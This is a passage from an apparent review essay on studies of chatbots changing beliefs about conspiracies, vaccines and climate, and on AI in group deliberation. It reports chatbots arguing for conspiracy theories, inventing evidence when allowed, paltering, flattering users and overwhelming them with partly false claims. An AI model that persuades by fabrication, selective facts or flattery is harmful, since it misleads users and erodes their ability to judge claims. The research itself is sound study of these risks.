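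Other participants stayed in the conversation but got angry. Wardle and colleagues quote one person in the original trial who wrote, "I can't argue with a computer." Another told the chatbot that it accepted whatever anyone wrote down as true, and several believed that liberals programme all chatbots. Wardle and colleagues worry that such people may leave with stronger beliefs or a lasting dislike of chatbots. The large average effects don't rule out stronger beliefs in some people, because the average can fall by 12 points even if a few people move the other way. Wardle and colleagues suggest interviewing the angry participants afterwards.

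Outside experiments, the angriest participants would never have started a conversation with a chatbot. In *Using generative AI to increase sceptics' engagement with climate science*, Bago, Muller and Bonnefon (2025) note that climate sceptics often avoid articles containing the facts, so they tried to make those articles more inviting. They had Llama 3, an open model from Meta, rewrite the headlines of real news articles to avoid clashing with the views of someone who thinks climate change isn't happening. Then 2,000 Americans, including just under 480 sceptics, used a mock social network that mixed climate headlines with other science headlines. Some saw the original climate headlines and others saw the rewritten ones.

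The share of climate articles that sceptics upvoted was about 11 percentage points higher when the headlines had been rewritten. The share they bookmarked to read later was about 7 points higher, but that difference could easily be chance. Everyone then read one climate article they had bookmarked. Their beliefs moved towards the scientific consensus by between 0.8 and 2.7 points out of 100, whichever kind of headline they had seen. This change is tiny, and some people may have revised their answers out of politeness, because the researchers reminded them of their earlier answers before inviting changes.

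Rewriting headlines to make facts more inviting also has risks. A professional fact-checker rejected 19 of the rewritten headlines as not accurate or relevant enough, leaving 28 for the experiment. One that passed replaced a headline stating that a satellite timelapse "does not disprove sea level rise" with "Experts say satellite images alone cannot detect sea level rise". A sceptic might well click on the second version, but he might also take it as support for his doubts. Judged by what a reasonable reader would conclude, it is worse than the original. Some sceptics also seemed more likely to regret bookmarking articles with rewritten headlines once they had read them.

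An earlier study, described in Wisconsin Energy Institute's *Chats with AI shift attitudes on climate change*, found a similar tension in conversation. Climate sceptics who talked to a chatbot were disappointed with the experience but came away more supportive of the scientific consensus. People don't usually return to an experience that disappointed them, even if it benefited them.

### Compared with looking it up

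People who choose to ask a chatbot a question mostly want to find something out, and could have used a search engine instead. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, whose survey of British voters is described above, also ran experiments with a total of 2,858 people. Some researched political issues with a chatbot, and others searched the web. Both groups became more likely to believe true statements and less likely to believe false ones, by about the same amount. This held across the issues, models and instructions the researchers tested.

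This result should reassure anyone who feared that chatbots would misinform voters, but it weakens the argument that they improve matters, because they produced almost no gain over the obvious alternative. Chatbots look better in the debunking trials partly because most of those trials compare a conversation about the belief with a conversation about something else.

Remshard and colleagues ran a similar comparison on climate change, with 1,201 Americans who were already concerned about it. The researchers asked them which personal actions do most to cut emissions, which even concerned people often get wrong. Participants either talked to a chatbot that had the relevant figures and tailored its advice, talked to an ordinary chatbot, searched the web, or did nothing. Those who talked to a chatbot started the conversation themselves and didn't know they would be tested afterwards, so the study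 was closer to everyday use than the debunking trials were.

People who used the specialised chatbot ranked the actions more accurately than those who used the ordinary one or did nothing, but not significantly more accurately than those who searched the web. The ordinary chatbot did little to improve people's rankings. On a simpler rating of the same actions, none of the groups differed. The specialised chatbot made people more willing than web search did to take the actions that matter most, but its effect on their rankings didn't explain this.

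Neither study directly tests people who would rather not learn the answer. Web search may suit someone who wants to know about emissions, but it may do less for the elder sister, who can search for "vaccine deaths cover-up" and read only the results she likes. An accurate chatbot would have to address her reasons. The shooting experiments provide some evidence for this advantage, because a list of facts with much of the relevant information changed people's beliefs less than a conversation did. Nobody has yet compared free web search with free conversation with an ordinary chatbot among people who hold a politicised false belief.

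### Which explanation of disagreement fits

The trials best support the simplest explanation, which is that many people held false beliefs partly because nobody had answered their particular reasons. Their beliefs shifted when a chatbot answered those reasons, and most of the effect disappeared when the chatbot did not use evidence. If people mainly wanted to protect their standing in a group, it is hard to see why a fact about a flagpole would matter to them so much more than a sympathetic story.

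Identity-protective cognition appears weaker than its supporters would have expected. In the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, participants estimated how many of the people close to them shared their conspiracy theory. Even the quarter who reported the most agreement moved about 7 points more than the comparison group. In the original trial, the effect was still present after two months, during which participants had presumably seen their friends.

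The climate trials are more consistent with the idea that group loyalty limits how far beliefs move. Republicans' beliefs changed less, and most of the effect had gone within a month. That is roughly what one would expect if people had returned to a group that disagreed, but also if they had forgotten the explanation or heard a new objection. There is little support for Kahan's suggested remedy of appealing to people's values or citing sources from their own side. ChatGPT rarely did either, and Czarnek and colleagues found that beliefs changed less when it did. However, ChatGPT chose when to make these appeals, so it may have used them mostly with the people who were hardest to persuade.

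Trust matters, but less than it did for Beth, who barely moved because she expected the chatbot to say "true" whatever the facts. *Just the Facts* combined three experiments and found that each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale added about 2 points to the effect. People with fairly low trust still moved by nearly 11 points. If someone's confidence falls from 80% to 69%, her odds go from 4 to about 2.2, so by Bayes' rule she has treated the conversation as 1.8 times as likely if her theory were false as if it were true. Beth's ratio for the chatbot's verdict was 1.06, and Anna's was 9. The calculation is rough, because the average combines people who moved a long way with people who didn't move at all.

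The difference may be that Beth heard only a verdict. The conversation without evidence was also little more than a verdict, and it lowered belief by less than 4 points. An argument gives a distrustful person something to check. Carl may not believe the chatbot about the rod, but he can look at the photograph again and see whether the top edge of the flag is straight. He can't do that with the Danish vaccine study, where he would have to trust the researchers, the registry and the chatbot's account of both. Many politicised questions are like this, which may be one reason climate sceptics moved less than people who doubted the moon landings.

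So premise 4 is true of some people and some beliefs. Many people, including some with a political stake in a false belief, become less sure of it when they are given good evidence that addresses their own reasons for holding it. Climate change is the only politicised scientific question that several trials have studied, and there the effect on people's general views is small and tends to fade. None of the trials recorded what people say about a belief once they are back among friends who share it.

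## Whether true claims have an advantage in persuasion

In most of those trials, the researchers told the chatbot in advance which side was right, but someone else could tell it the opposite. If a chatbot can talk the elder sister into a false belief about vaccine deaths as easily as out of one, the trials show only that chatbots are persuasive, and whether they help people find the truth depends on who writes their instructions.

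A truth advantage exists if, with equal skill and effort on both sides, the true claim persuades more. Researchers can measure it by having the same chatbot argue for the truth with some people and for the falsehood with others:

truth advantage = average movement towards the truth − average movement towards the falsehood.

The comparison is fair only if people start near the middle of the scale, because someone who already rates a claim at 95 out of 100 can raise that rating by only five points.

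It isn't obvious whether true claims should be more persuasive than false ones. True claims usually have more good evidence behind them, and evidence produced most of the effect in the debunking trials. But a liar can invent whatever evidence would be most convincing, and someone who can't check it may find it just as persuasive.

### The same chatbot on both sides

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked with a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true.

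| Chatbot | Average rise in belief when it argued for the theory (points out of 100) | Average fall when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

Without the instruction about accuracy, true claims were not consistently more persuasive than false ones. In the first experiment, the actual difference could plausibly be anything from 4 points in favour of the false claims to 1 point in favour of the true ones. OpenAI's ordinary safeguards made no difference, since the standard GPT-4o argued for the theory in 97% of the conversations where the researchers told it to. However, true claims produced large changes more often. In the first experiment, 16% of those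 who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

In the first two experiments, people also preferred the chatbot that misled them. They rated its arguments as stronger and its information as newer, and found it less adversarial. Costello and colleagues suggest this is partly because people had picked theories they half believed, and this chatbot agreed with them. Training a chatbot on ratings like these would reward it for misleading people.

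Participants who had heard the case for a conspiracy then had a second conversation, in which a chatbot told them they had been misled and rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below its level before the first conversation. So the false beliefs were easy to correct, at least when the correction came within minutes and a list of the lies was available. Outside an experiment, nobody keeps such a list, and people may have repeated the theory to friends before a correction arrives.

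Instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut its success at promoting conspiracy theories by almost two-thirds but did not significantly change its success at debunking them. The drop occurred partly because GPT-4o failed to argue for the theory in 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. It often started setting out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Even when it did argue for the theory, it was only 64% as effective as it was without the instruction.

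A chatbot could still mislead people by choosing true facts that suggest a false conclusion, which is known as paltering. It would be paltering if it told the elder sister only that thousands of deaths have been reported after vaccination. In the experiment with the standard GPT-4o, even the most accurate quarter of the conversations promoting a conspiracy raised belief in it by 11.5 points. A fact-checker who checked each claim in one of those conversations would find little to correct.

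The instruction gives true claims an advantage because it restricts chatbots arguing for falsehoods more than those arguing for the truth, which have little need to lie. But it only works if somebody includes it. In the fourth experiment, the researchers gave four newer models permission to invent evidence. When arguing for a conspiracy, Claude made false claims 41% of the time, Grok 82% and Gemini 89%. GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote it, and belief fell by 14 points. Developers can evidently build a capable model that resists such instructions, but most of those whose models were tested had not.

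What people said they would post showed a clear truth advantage. Before and after the fourth experiment's conversations, participants wrote a social media post about their theory and rated how likely they were to share it. After a debunking conversation, the share who would post in favour of the theory fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. When a chatbot promoted the theory, the share who would post in favour rose by at most 9 points with any model, which could be due to chance. People may be more careful about what they say publicly than about what they privately believe. The posts were hypothetical, though, and the elder sister's family group chat may feel less public than a social network.

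*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) also compared chatbots with people who were paid to persuade. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than the humans at steering participants towards correct answers, but DeepSeek v3 did not. The chatbots outperformed the humans more consistently when the task was to steer participants towards wrong answers.

### More claims, less accuracy

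In ordinary politics, the two sides rarely put in equal effort, so it also matters what makes a chatbot more persuasive and whether that also makes it less accurate. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models try to persuade nearly 77,000 British adults on 707 political issues, then checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 of the models' claims.

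Post-training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%. In the more successful method, the researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. Developers use similar scoring in ordinary post-training, but there replies are scored on how much they please people. The method raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, matching a much larger commercial model. It added far less to commercial models, about 0.6 points on average.

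Changing the instructions raised persuasiveness by up to 27%. Models moved opinions by 8.3 points on average when told simply to be as persuasive as possible, and by 10.6 when told to concentrate on facts and evidence. Appealing to the person's moral values worked worse than the simple instruction, and tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point. The number of checkable claims the model made best explained these differences.

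Accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. But when the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The training method described above reduced accuracy by about 2 percentage points. For a chatbot that combined all the most persuasive features, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated an effect of 26.5 points on people who initially disagreed, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate.

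The false claims weren't necessarily what persuaded people. David Rand, one of the researchers, gave a simpler explanation in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*: a chatbot that has to produce a great many facts eventually runs out of good ones. In one version of the experiment, the researchers told a model to make facts up, and it persuaded people no better. This is weak evidence, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Still, across all the conditions, inaccurate claims didn't increase persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims. Because most of the issues were policy questions on which neither side was simply true, the study can't measure a truth advantage directly, but it does suggest that inaccuracy does little to make persuaders less effective.

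Elections provide a similar test. Lin and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for a candidate in the United States, Canada and Poland, and told them to stick to the facts. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that support for the chatbot's candidate in the US rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and that about a third of the effect remained a month later. Chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. According to Science News, Harris voters moved almost 4 points towards Trump, while Trump voters moved about 2.3 points towards Harris, so the less accurate chatbots did at least as well with the other side's voters. This isn't evidence that inaccuracy helps, because the two groups may have differed in how open they were to persuasion. But if voters could spot the inaccurate claims and discount them, one would expect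 the pro-Harris chatbots to have had the larger effect.

### Chatbots against expert persuaders

Even skilled people may be unable to match AI's persuasiveness when they argue for the truth. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues and paid them to prepare. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more. Coaching, which included practice against the AI that had beaten them, narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

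The AI's lead came from speed. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI wrote nearly 300 words almost at once. It made about 37 checkable claims in a typical conversation, more than two a minute. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 claims and only tied with the coached debaters.

People in these conversations could barely tell when claims were false. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at just 0.05 with how strongly the listener felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also as closely associated as accurate ones with listeners feeling that they had learned a lot.

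These results matter for the sisters because the advantage of true claims depends on both sides putting in equal effort. If the elder sister gets 37 claims from a chatbot and the younger answers them herself, the younger may lose the argument even if she is right. The AI's effect on opinions does fade, and had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers recontacted people 5 to 10 months later. But people who use a chatbot every day don't have to rely on their memory of one conversation.

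### Two chatbots that disagree

One remedy would be to give the other side a chatbot too. AI safety researchers proposed a similar setup, called AI debate, for supervising systems that know more than their supervisors. Two models argue for opposite answers, and a judge decides between them. The researchers hope that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one when an equally able opponent can point out its flaws.

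Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested this on 68 Americans, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged whether specific claims were true, such as one about how well homemade masks block the virus compared with surgical ones. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers and the participant could question both. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single copy argued for an answer that was right half the time.

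| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, all judges | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Consultancy, all judges | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Debate, mainstream judges | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Consultancy, mainstream judges | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Debate, sceptical judges | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Consultancy, sceptical judges | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Judges were about 10 percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Most of that difference came from mainstream judges, whom the single consultant often talked out of correct answers. The 4.7-point difference among sceptical judges could easily be due to chance. The debates about climate claims used only language models as judges, so they provide no evidence on whether debate helps people with climate questions.

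The consultancy sessions contain a hint of a truth advantage. When the consultant was right and the judge was wrong, 75% of judges switched to the right answer. When the consultant was wrong and the judge was right, 51% switched to the wrong one. The comparison isn't clean, because judges who started out wrong may have been less sure of themselves. But it also shows why a truth advantage may not be enough. Suppose a share q of people are right to begin with, and a chatbot that is wrong half the time contradicts them. If it wins over a share t of people when it is right and a share f when it is wrong, accuracy rises only if

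(1 − q) × t > q × f.

In these sessions q was about 0.63, so the left side was 0.37 × 0.75, or 0.28, and the right side was 0.63 × 0.51, or 0.32. Accuracy fell even though the truth was more persuasive, because more people started out right than wrong. Most people are already right about most settled questions, so a chatbot that often argues for falsehoods could do harm even if the truth is more persuasive.

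A later study supports the finding that debate works better than a single advocate, but its result is modest. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about little-known scientific and technological developments. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, while a single consultant brought no improvement. Guessing between the two possible answers would give 50%. Accuracy on a related question that the debaters had not discussed rose from 51% to 58%, which could be chance. Because the topics were little known, few participants can have felt that loyalty to friends or a party was at stake.

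Debate has a drawback when the question is settled. A debate over whether vaccines cause autism would give half the time to a retracted study, which is false balance, and would probably lead some people to reject the truth. In Rahman and colleagues' debates, mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of sessions, compared with 22.9% under consultancy. A chatbot that simply gave the right answer and its evidence might do better still. Debate makes more sense for questions such as the origin of COVID-19, or when nobody knows which chatbot to believe.

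### Evidence, volume and trust

A conversation can change someone's mind by giving her reasons she can check, by overwhelming her with claims she can't check, or by exploiting her trust. Only the first clearly favours the truth. If the chatbot had invented the rod that held up the moon flag, Carl could have found out by looking at the photograph. Someone who receives 37 claims in 15 minutes can't look them all up, so the invented ones can be as persuasive as the rest.

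Trust favours the truth only if people withdraw it from sources that are wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues tested whether they do in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). People answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. When they saw the correct answer after each conversation, they learned quickly whether to trust it. A chatbot with a record of being right persuaded them 67% of the time, while one with a record of being wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. When they didn't see the answers, the chatbot that was always wrong still persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that was always right.

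Politicised science is mostly like the second case. A mother who follows a chatbot's advice about the MMR vaccine won't find out from her own child whether vaccines cause autism, because most children aren't autistic, vaccinated or not. In those experiments, being right gave the chatbot an advantage only with people who were already very confident in their answers, and flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success.

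Across the four conspiracy experiments, people who trusted AI more were also more easily persuaded both for and against a theory, while frequent users were harder to persuade. Political views made no reliable difference. Warning people may help in some cases. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment with 2,144 Americans who held views about the economy that most economists reject. ChatGPT was less persuasive when people had first read that its training data favoured the other party's sources. But ChatGPT was arguing for the economists' view and had instructions to remain truthful, so in this case distrust helped people keep mistaken views.

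### The objection from autonomy

Even a chatbot that argues only for the truth might wrong the people it persuades. In *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, Argyle writes that citizens in an ideal democracy would change their minds through the "unforced force of the better argument". Someone who designs a chatbot to change minds has chosen the belief before the conversation starts. The designer therefore sees the user's reasons as obstacles, and if the user raises a good objection, the chatbot's task is to get round it. Even if the designer is right, this treats the user as something to be managed, as a doctor does by hiding the correct pill in a patient's dinner.

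The natural reply is that a good conversational partner answers a stated doubt with evidence. If the elder sister says that her neighbour died two weeks after his second dose, telling her how researchers check such deaths is more respectful than avoiding the subject for fear of influencing her. She can reject the explanation, and it would be condescending to decide for her that she couldn't cope with hearing it.

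Openness about the intent to persuade answers part of the objection, because people are not being influenced without their knowledge. Participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes, and a warning did little to weaken the debunking conversations in *Just the Facts*. But knowing that a chatbot is trying to persuade them doesn't tell people whether its claims are true, so respecting their judgement also means giving them what they need to assess those claims.

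The objection therefore holds against only some chatbot designs. Useful tests of a design include whether the chatbot would have argued differently if the evidence had been different, and whether it concedes when the user makes a sound point.

| Design | How it mainly changes minds | Is it what a good partner does? |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the user's own doubt, shows its sources and concedes sound points | Reasons she can check | Yes |
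| Has two models argue and rebut each other, with sources | Reasons she can compare | Yes, if the question is open |
| Aims to win her over using only accurate claims | Reasons, but possibly a misleading selection | Only if it includes the facts that count against its case |
| Supplies as many facts as possible | Volume | No, even if most of the facts are true |
| Learns from past conversations which replies change minds | Whatever worked before | No, because a false reply that works earns the same reward |
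| Flatters her or plays on her loyalty to it | Trust | No |

The original debunking trials fall between the first and third rows. Their chatbot responded to people's own reasons, but it was told to persuade them and was given no instruction to concede anything. In *Just the Facts*, neither telling the chatbot to persuade nor having it write long replies made the conversations noticeably more effective. A developer who wants to correct a false belief can therefore have the chatbot give the elder sister a few relevant facts, tell her where they come from, and leave her time to look them up.

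## Chatbots in discussions between people

Once the elder sister has looked up a chatbot's facts, she will probably discuss them with her family. Premise 5, that individual changes of mind add up to a public that corrects its errors better, depends partly on how such discussions go. Chatbots have begun to take part in them: some reword people's messages, some draft statements that a group might agree on, and Grok answers questions during public arguments on X. Researchers have mostly measured whether these chatbots help people get on better or bring their opinions closer together, both of which can happen without anyone moving closer to the truth.

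### Civility, moderation, agreement and accuracy

A discussion can improve in four ways that are easy to confuse:

- Civility is how people treat and regard one another, whatever they believe.
- Moderation is movement towards the middle of a scale of opinion.
- Agreement is a smaller distance between people's opinions, wherever on the scale they end up.
- Accuracy is movement towards what the evidence supports.

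Suppose the sisters each rate, from 0 to 100, how confident they are that vaccines don't cause autism. The evidence is strong enough to treat 100 as the right answer.

| | Before | After a friendly compromise | After the elder accepts the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elder sister's confidence | 20 | 45 | 90 |
| Younger sister's confidence | 95 | 60 | 95 |
| Average distance from the middle (50) | 37.5 | 7.5 | 42.5 |
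| Gap between the sisters | 75 | 15 | 5 |
| Average distance from the right answer (100) | 42.5 | 47.5 | 7.5 |

After the compromise, the sisters get along better, hold more moderate views and agree more. But their views are less accurate on average, because the younger sister has lost more accuracy than the elder has gained. If the elder accepts the evidence instead, both end up with strong views, and a researcher who measured only moderation would count the conversation as a failure.

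Civility is still worth having when nobody's beliefs improve. Sisters who are on speaking terms can correct each other next month.

### Rewording messages

A chatbot can help with civility without joining the argument. For *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) recruited 1,574 Americans in October 2022 and paired them with people who disagreed with them about gun laws to discuss the subject online. In some pairs, chosen at random, one person had an assistant built on GPT-3, an OpenAI model that predates ChatGPT. On every other turn, the assistant held back the user's message and offered three rewordings: one restated the partner's point, one acknowledged that people could reasonably see things differently, and one was more polite. The user could send any of these, edit them or keep the original wording. Users accepted about two-thirds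 of the suggestions.

The assistant mainly benefited the conversation partners of the people using it. When it made at least one suggestion, these partners rated the conversation 4 percentage points higher than people in ordinary chats did, on questions such as whether they had felt heard. They also scored 2.5 points higher on democratic reciprocity, the willingness to give opponents the same hearing one wants for oneself. After four or more suggestions, the gain in reciprocity was about 6 points. The assistant's users did not rate the conversation more highly, but their reciprocity rose almost as much as their partners' did. Nearly three months later, the researchers found none of these effects.

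The assistant didn't change people's views on gun laws more than an ordinary chat did. This was what Argyle and colleagues wanted, because they were trying to improve conversations without pushing people towards a position.

Argyle and colleagues found that the rewordings contained more hedges than the messages they replaced, which is worrying for factual disputes. Hedging suits a preference, as in "I think stricter checks might help", but it can weaken a factual claim. If the younger sister types "vaccines don't cause autism" and an assistant offers "I can see why you're worried, and I feel vaccines may not be the cause", it has softened the claim as well as the tone. The researchers checked that the rewordings stayed on the same topics, and this one would pass that check. An assistant for arguments about science would have to soften the tone without weakening the finding.

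### An opponent who listens

People can also practise on a chatbot before they argue with each other. In *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, Hruschka and Appel had 1,035 Americans chat with a bot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Participants first gave their views on the war in Ukraine, the budget deficit, gun regulation and energy policy. The bot then argued against each person on the issue where her view was most extreme. One version was blunt, while another acknowledged her points, hedged its own and asked about her views. A comparison group chatted about firefighters.

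Bots that argued back moderated people's views by a little over a quarter of a standard deviation compared with the chat about firefighters, and the blunt bot did this as well as the one that listened. But people who had talked to the listening bot felt warmer towards those who disagreed with them than people who had talked to the blunt one did, by 0.55 standard deviations on a scale from cold to warm. They were also more willing to talk to such a person in future, by 0.29 standard deviations. In the first experiment, a bot that politely acknowledged people's points but asked no questions left them feeling no warmer towards opponents than the chat about firefighters did.

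This fits the debunking trials, in which evidence changed beliefs and rapport-building made little difference. A chatbot's arguments seem to change people's opinions, while its manner affects how they feel about people who disagree with them.

It is less clear whether people stay receptive after the conversation. They copied the listening bot's style while talking to it, but were no more receptive than anyone else when they then replied to another participant's opinion on a different topic. Hruschka and Appel took all their measurements straight after the conversation, so their results don't show whether any effect lasts.

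They deliberately chose issues on which a less extreme view seemed a reasonable goal, and they warn against trying to depolarise a dispute in which one side's position is racist or sexist. The same warning applies to disputes over settled questions of fact.

### Moving people to the middle

In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, a paper from the German economic research institute ZEW, Walter (2025) explicitly aimed to move people to the midpoint of a scale. In December 2024, 811 Americans rated how much the US should support Ukraine, from 1 (stop all support) to 7 (do whatever it takes to help Ukraine win). Walter excluded anyone who chose 4, which meant keeping support at its current level. GPT-4o then spent up to six minutes trying to bring each remaining person to 4, using fact-checked arguments suited to the side they started from.

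The distance from the midpoint fell by 0.39 points more than in a comparison group, and some of this effect was still detectable a month later. The gap between liberals and conservatives narrowed by 15%, although most people didn't change their answer. The comparison group talked to a chatbot instructed to make them more confident in their existing view, which could have exaggerated the difference. But the gap between liberals and conservatives in that group stayed the same, so any exaggeration was probably small.

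A second experiment, with 838 people, was about reducing immigration. Some participants talked to the chatbot, some talked to a person who would earn a dollar for moving them towards the middle, and some read the list of arguments that both persuaders had. The three methods did not differ significantly, and the list did at least as well as the chatbot. People enjoyed the chatbot more, but those who talked to it were no more generous than the other participants when they had a dollar to share with someone from the other side.

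Walter defends the midpoint as a natural, neutral reference point because people broadly want less polarisation but disagree about which position everyone should move to. It was also the most popular answer before he excluded the people who chose it. His defence is fair for a policy preference, because someone who wants to end aid and someone who wants unlimited aid can each get part of what they want, and neither need be wrong about anything. But the midpoint isn't entirely neutral, since "keep the current level" favours whatever the government is doing, and a scale with different end points would have a different middle.

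The defence fails for an empirical claim because the truth need not lie between two people's opinions. On a scale of belief, the midpoint means 50% confidence, which is right only if the evidence is evenly balanced. Most Americans in the Annenberg poll already sided with the pediatricians on vaccines and autism, so a chatbot that moved everyone to the middle on that question would mostly move people who were already right.

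### Which side to argue

Teachers have long tried to open students' minds by making them argue for the side they reject. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works when the opponent is a chatbot. Their 527 American participants argued for or against their own view on topics such as postal voting, oil drilling and the CDC's health policies. Most argued with an AI that took the opposite side, in either a combative debate or a cooperative discussion, while 58 wrote essays instead.

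Contrary to the researchers' expectations, arguing for one's own side worked better at first. It did more to narrow the gap between people's feelings towards those who agreed with them and those who disagreed (by 0.21 standard deviations), and moved their opinions further towards the other side (0.20). Those who argued against their own view benefited more from a discussion than from a debate. They were also less able to see the other side's perspective than people who had written an essay on the same task (0.53). A plausible reason is that the AI had spent the session giving them good arguments for what they already believed.

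Overall, the AI did not reduce hostility more than the essays did. It did worse on one measure, support for democratic norms, which was lower among people who had argued for their own side with the AI than among those who had done so in an essay. These comparisons are rough because so few participants wrote essays. Participants' understanding of other people's perspectives rose in the two weeks after they argued against their own view, but this analysis was unplanned and the matching essay group had only ten people.

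The exercise has a drawback on questions of fact that it doesn't have on postal voting. If the younger sister argues for her own side, the AI has to argue that vaccines cause autism. The more effective version of the exercise would therefore expose people who are right to a fluent argument for a false claim.

Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, found that a chatbot could change people's feelings towards political parties without changing their views on the issue discussed. The chatbot spoke as a Democrat or a Republican to 1,983 Americans and either agreed or disagreed with them about an issue they had picked. Compared with people whose own side had agreed with them, those who met an opponent who agreed with them ended with an 11% smaller gap between their feelings towards the two parties. Meeting a member of their own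 party who disagreed reduced the gap by about 7%, but mostly because people liked their own party less, which may not be an improvement. After a month, these differences had gone.

### Drafting a statement for the group

The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind named after the philosopher, has the more ambitious task of finding a statement that a divided group can endorse. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Suppose a small group is discussing whether schools should require vaccination.

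1. Each member privately writes down her opinion.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts a number of possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts, from what each member wrote, how she would rank the drafts.
4. The software combines the predicted rankings with a voting rule that compares the drafts in pairs, and shows the group the winners.
5. Members rank these and write criticisms of the leading one.
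6. The language model redrafts the statement in the light of the criticisms, and the selection runs again.

The members never talk to one another. In several experiments with 5,734 people in the UK, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time and rated them as clearer and less biased. Members' views often moved closer together afterwards. The revised statements took dissenters' criticisms into account. The researchers found similar results in an online citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the public.

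Such a statement could be useful on whether schools should require vaccination. It might propose a requirement with medical exemptions and help for parents who have missed appointments. But the machine picks the draft it predicts the group will endorse, and it has no step for checking facts. If the group were discussing whether vaccines cause autism, the draft with the best predicted ranking might be "Parents deserve clear answers, and more research is needed". Everyone could sign it, including people who think the answer is already clear and people who think doctors are hiding it. This resembles sycophancy towards a whole group. Accurate information gets into the statement only if a member adds it and the others don't object.

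### Should a model do this at all?

In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, the philosophers Lazar and Manuali (2024) review projects of this kind, which have used language models to summarise what citizens say, combine their opinions into statements, stand in for individuals, and facilitate discussion. One project, Generative Social Choice, used GPT-4 to write new statements and predict who would support them. Of the participants, 84% said the statement assigned to them captured their view on abortion policy "excellently" or "exceptionally". Another project trained models on Brazilian survey data to predict each person's political preferences, so that a model could eventually take that person's place in a collective decision.

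Lazar and Manuali object that some parts of democracy have value apart from the decisions they produce. If citizens are supposed to hear one another out, a model can't do that for them, even if it accurately predicts what they would have said. They also argue that a society with unequal power and deep moral disagreements needs fair and transparent procedures to settle whose interests give way. A prediction that most people will like a statement can't replace a vote, because a vote at least lets the losers see how they lost.

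They would therefore keep language models well away from formal decisions. But they think models could strengthen the informal public sphere, where people look for information, form groups and hold politicians to account. That sphere includes the family group chat and most argument about politicised science. So their objection applies to a Habermas Machine whose statement a council adopts as the people's decision, but not to one that gives a group something to discuss.

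### A consensus nobody reached

Polis, an open-source program that Taiwan's government has often used, finds common ground without a language model, though its makers have been experimenting with adding one. Participants write comments of up to 140 characters and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's, but they can't reply. The software uses standard statistical methods to sort people with similar voting patterns into opinion groups. Comments that get the most agreement in every group become "consensus comments".

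The anthropologist Connor (2026), in *Computing consensus*, argues that Polis changes the meaning of consensus from something people reach by talking to a pattern that a computer finds in their votes. She calls the results "illusions of consensus". Rogier de la Rive Box, who leads a civic association near Amsterdam, told her that his group gave up on Polis after one trial. The statements it had identified as consensus were unrelated in substance, and he thinks real consensus requires people to discuss things in person.

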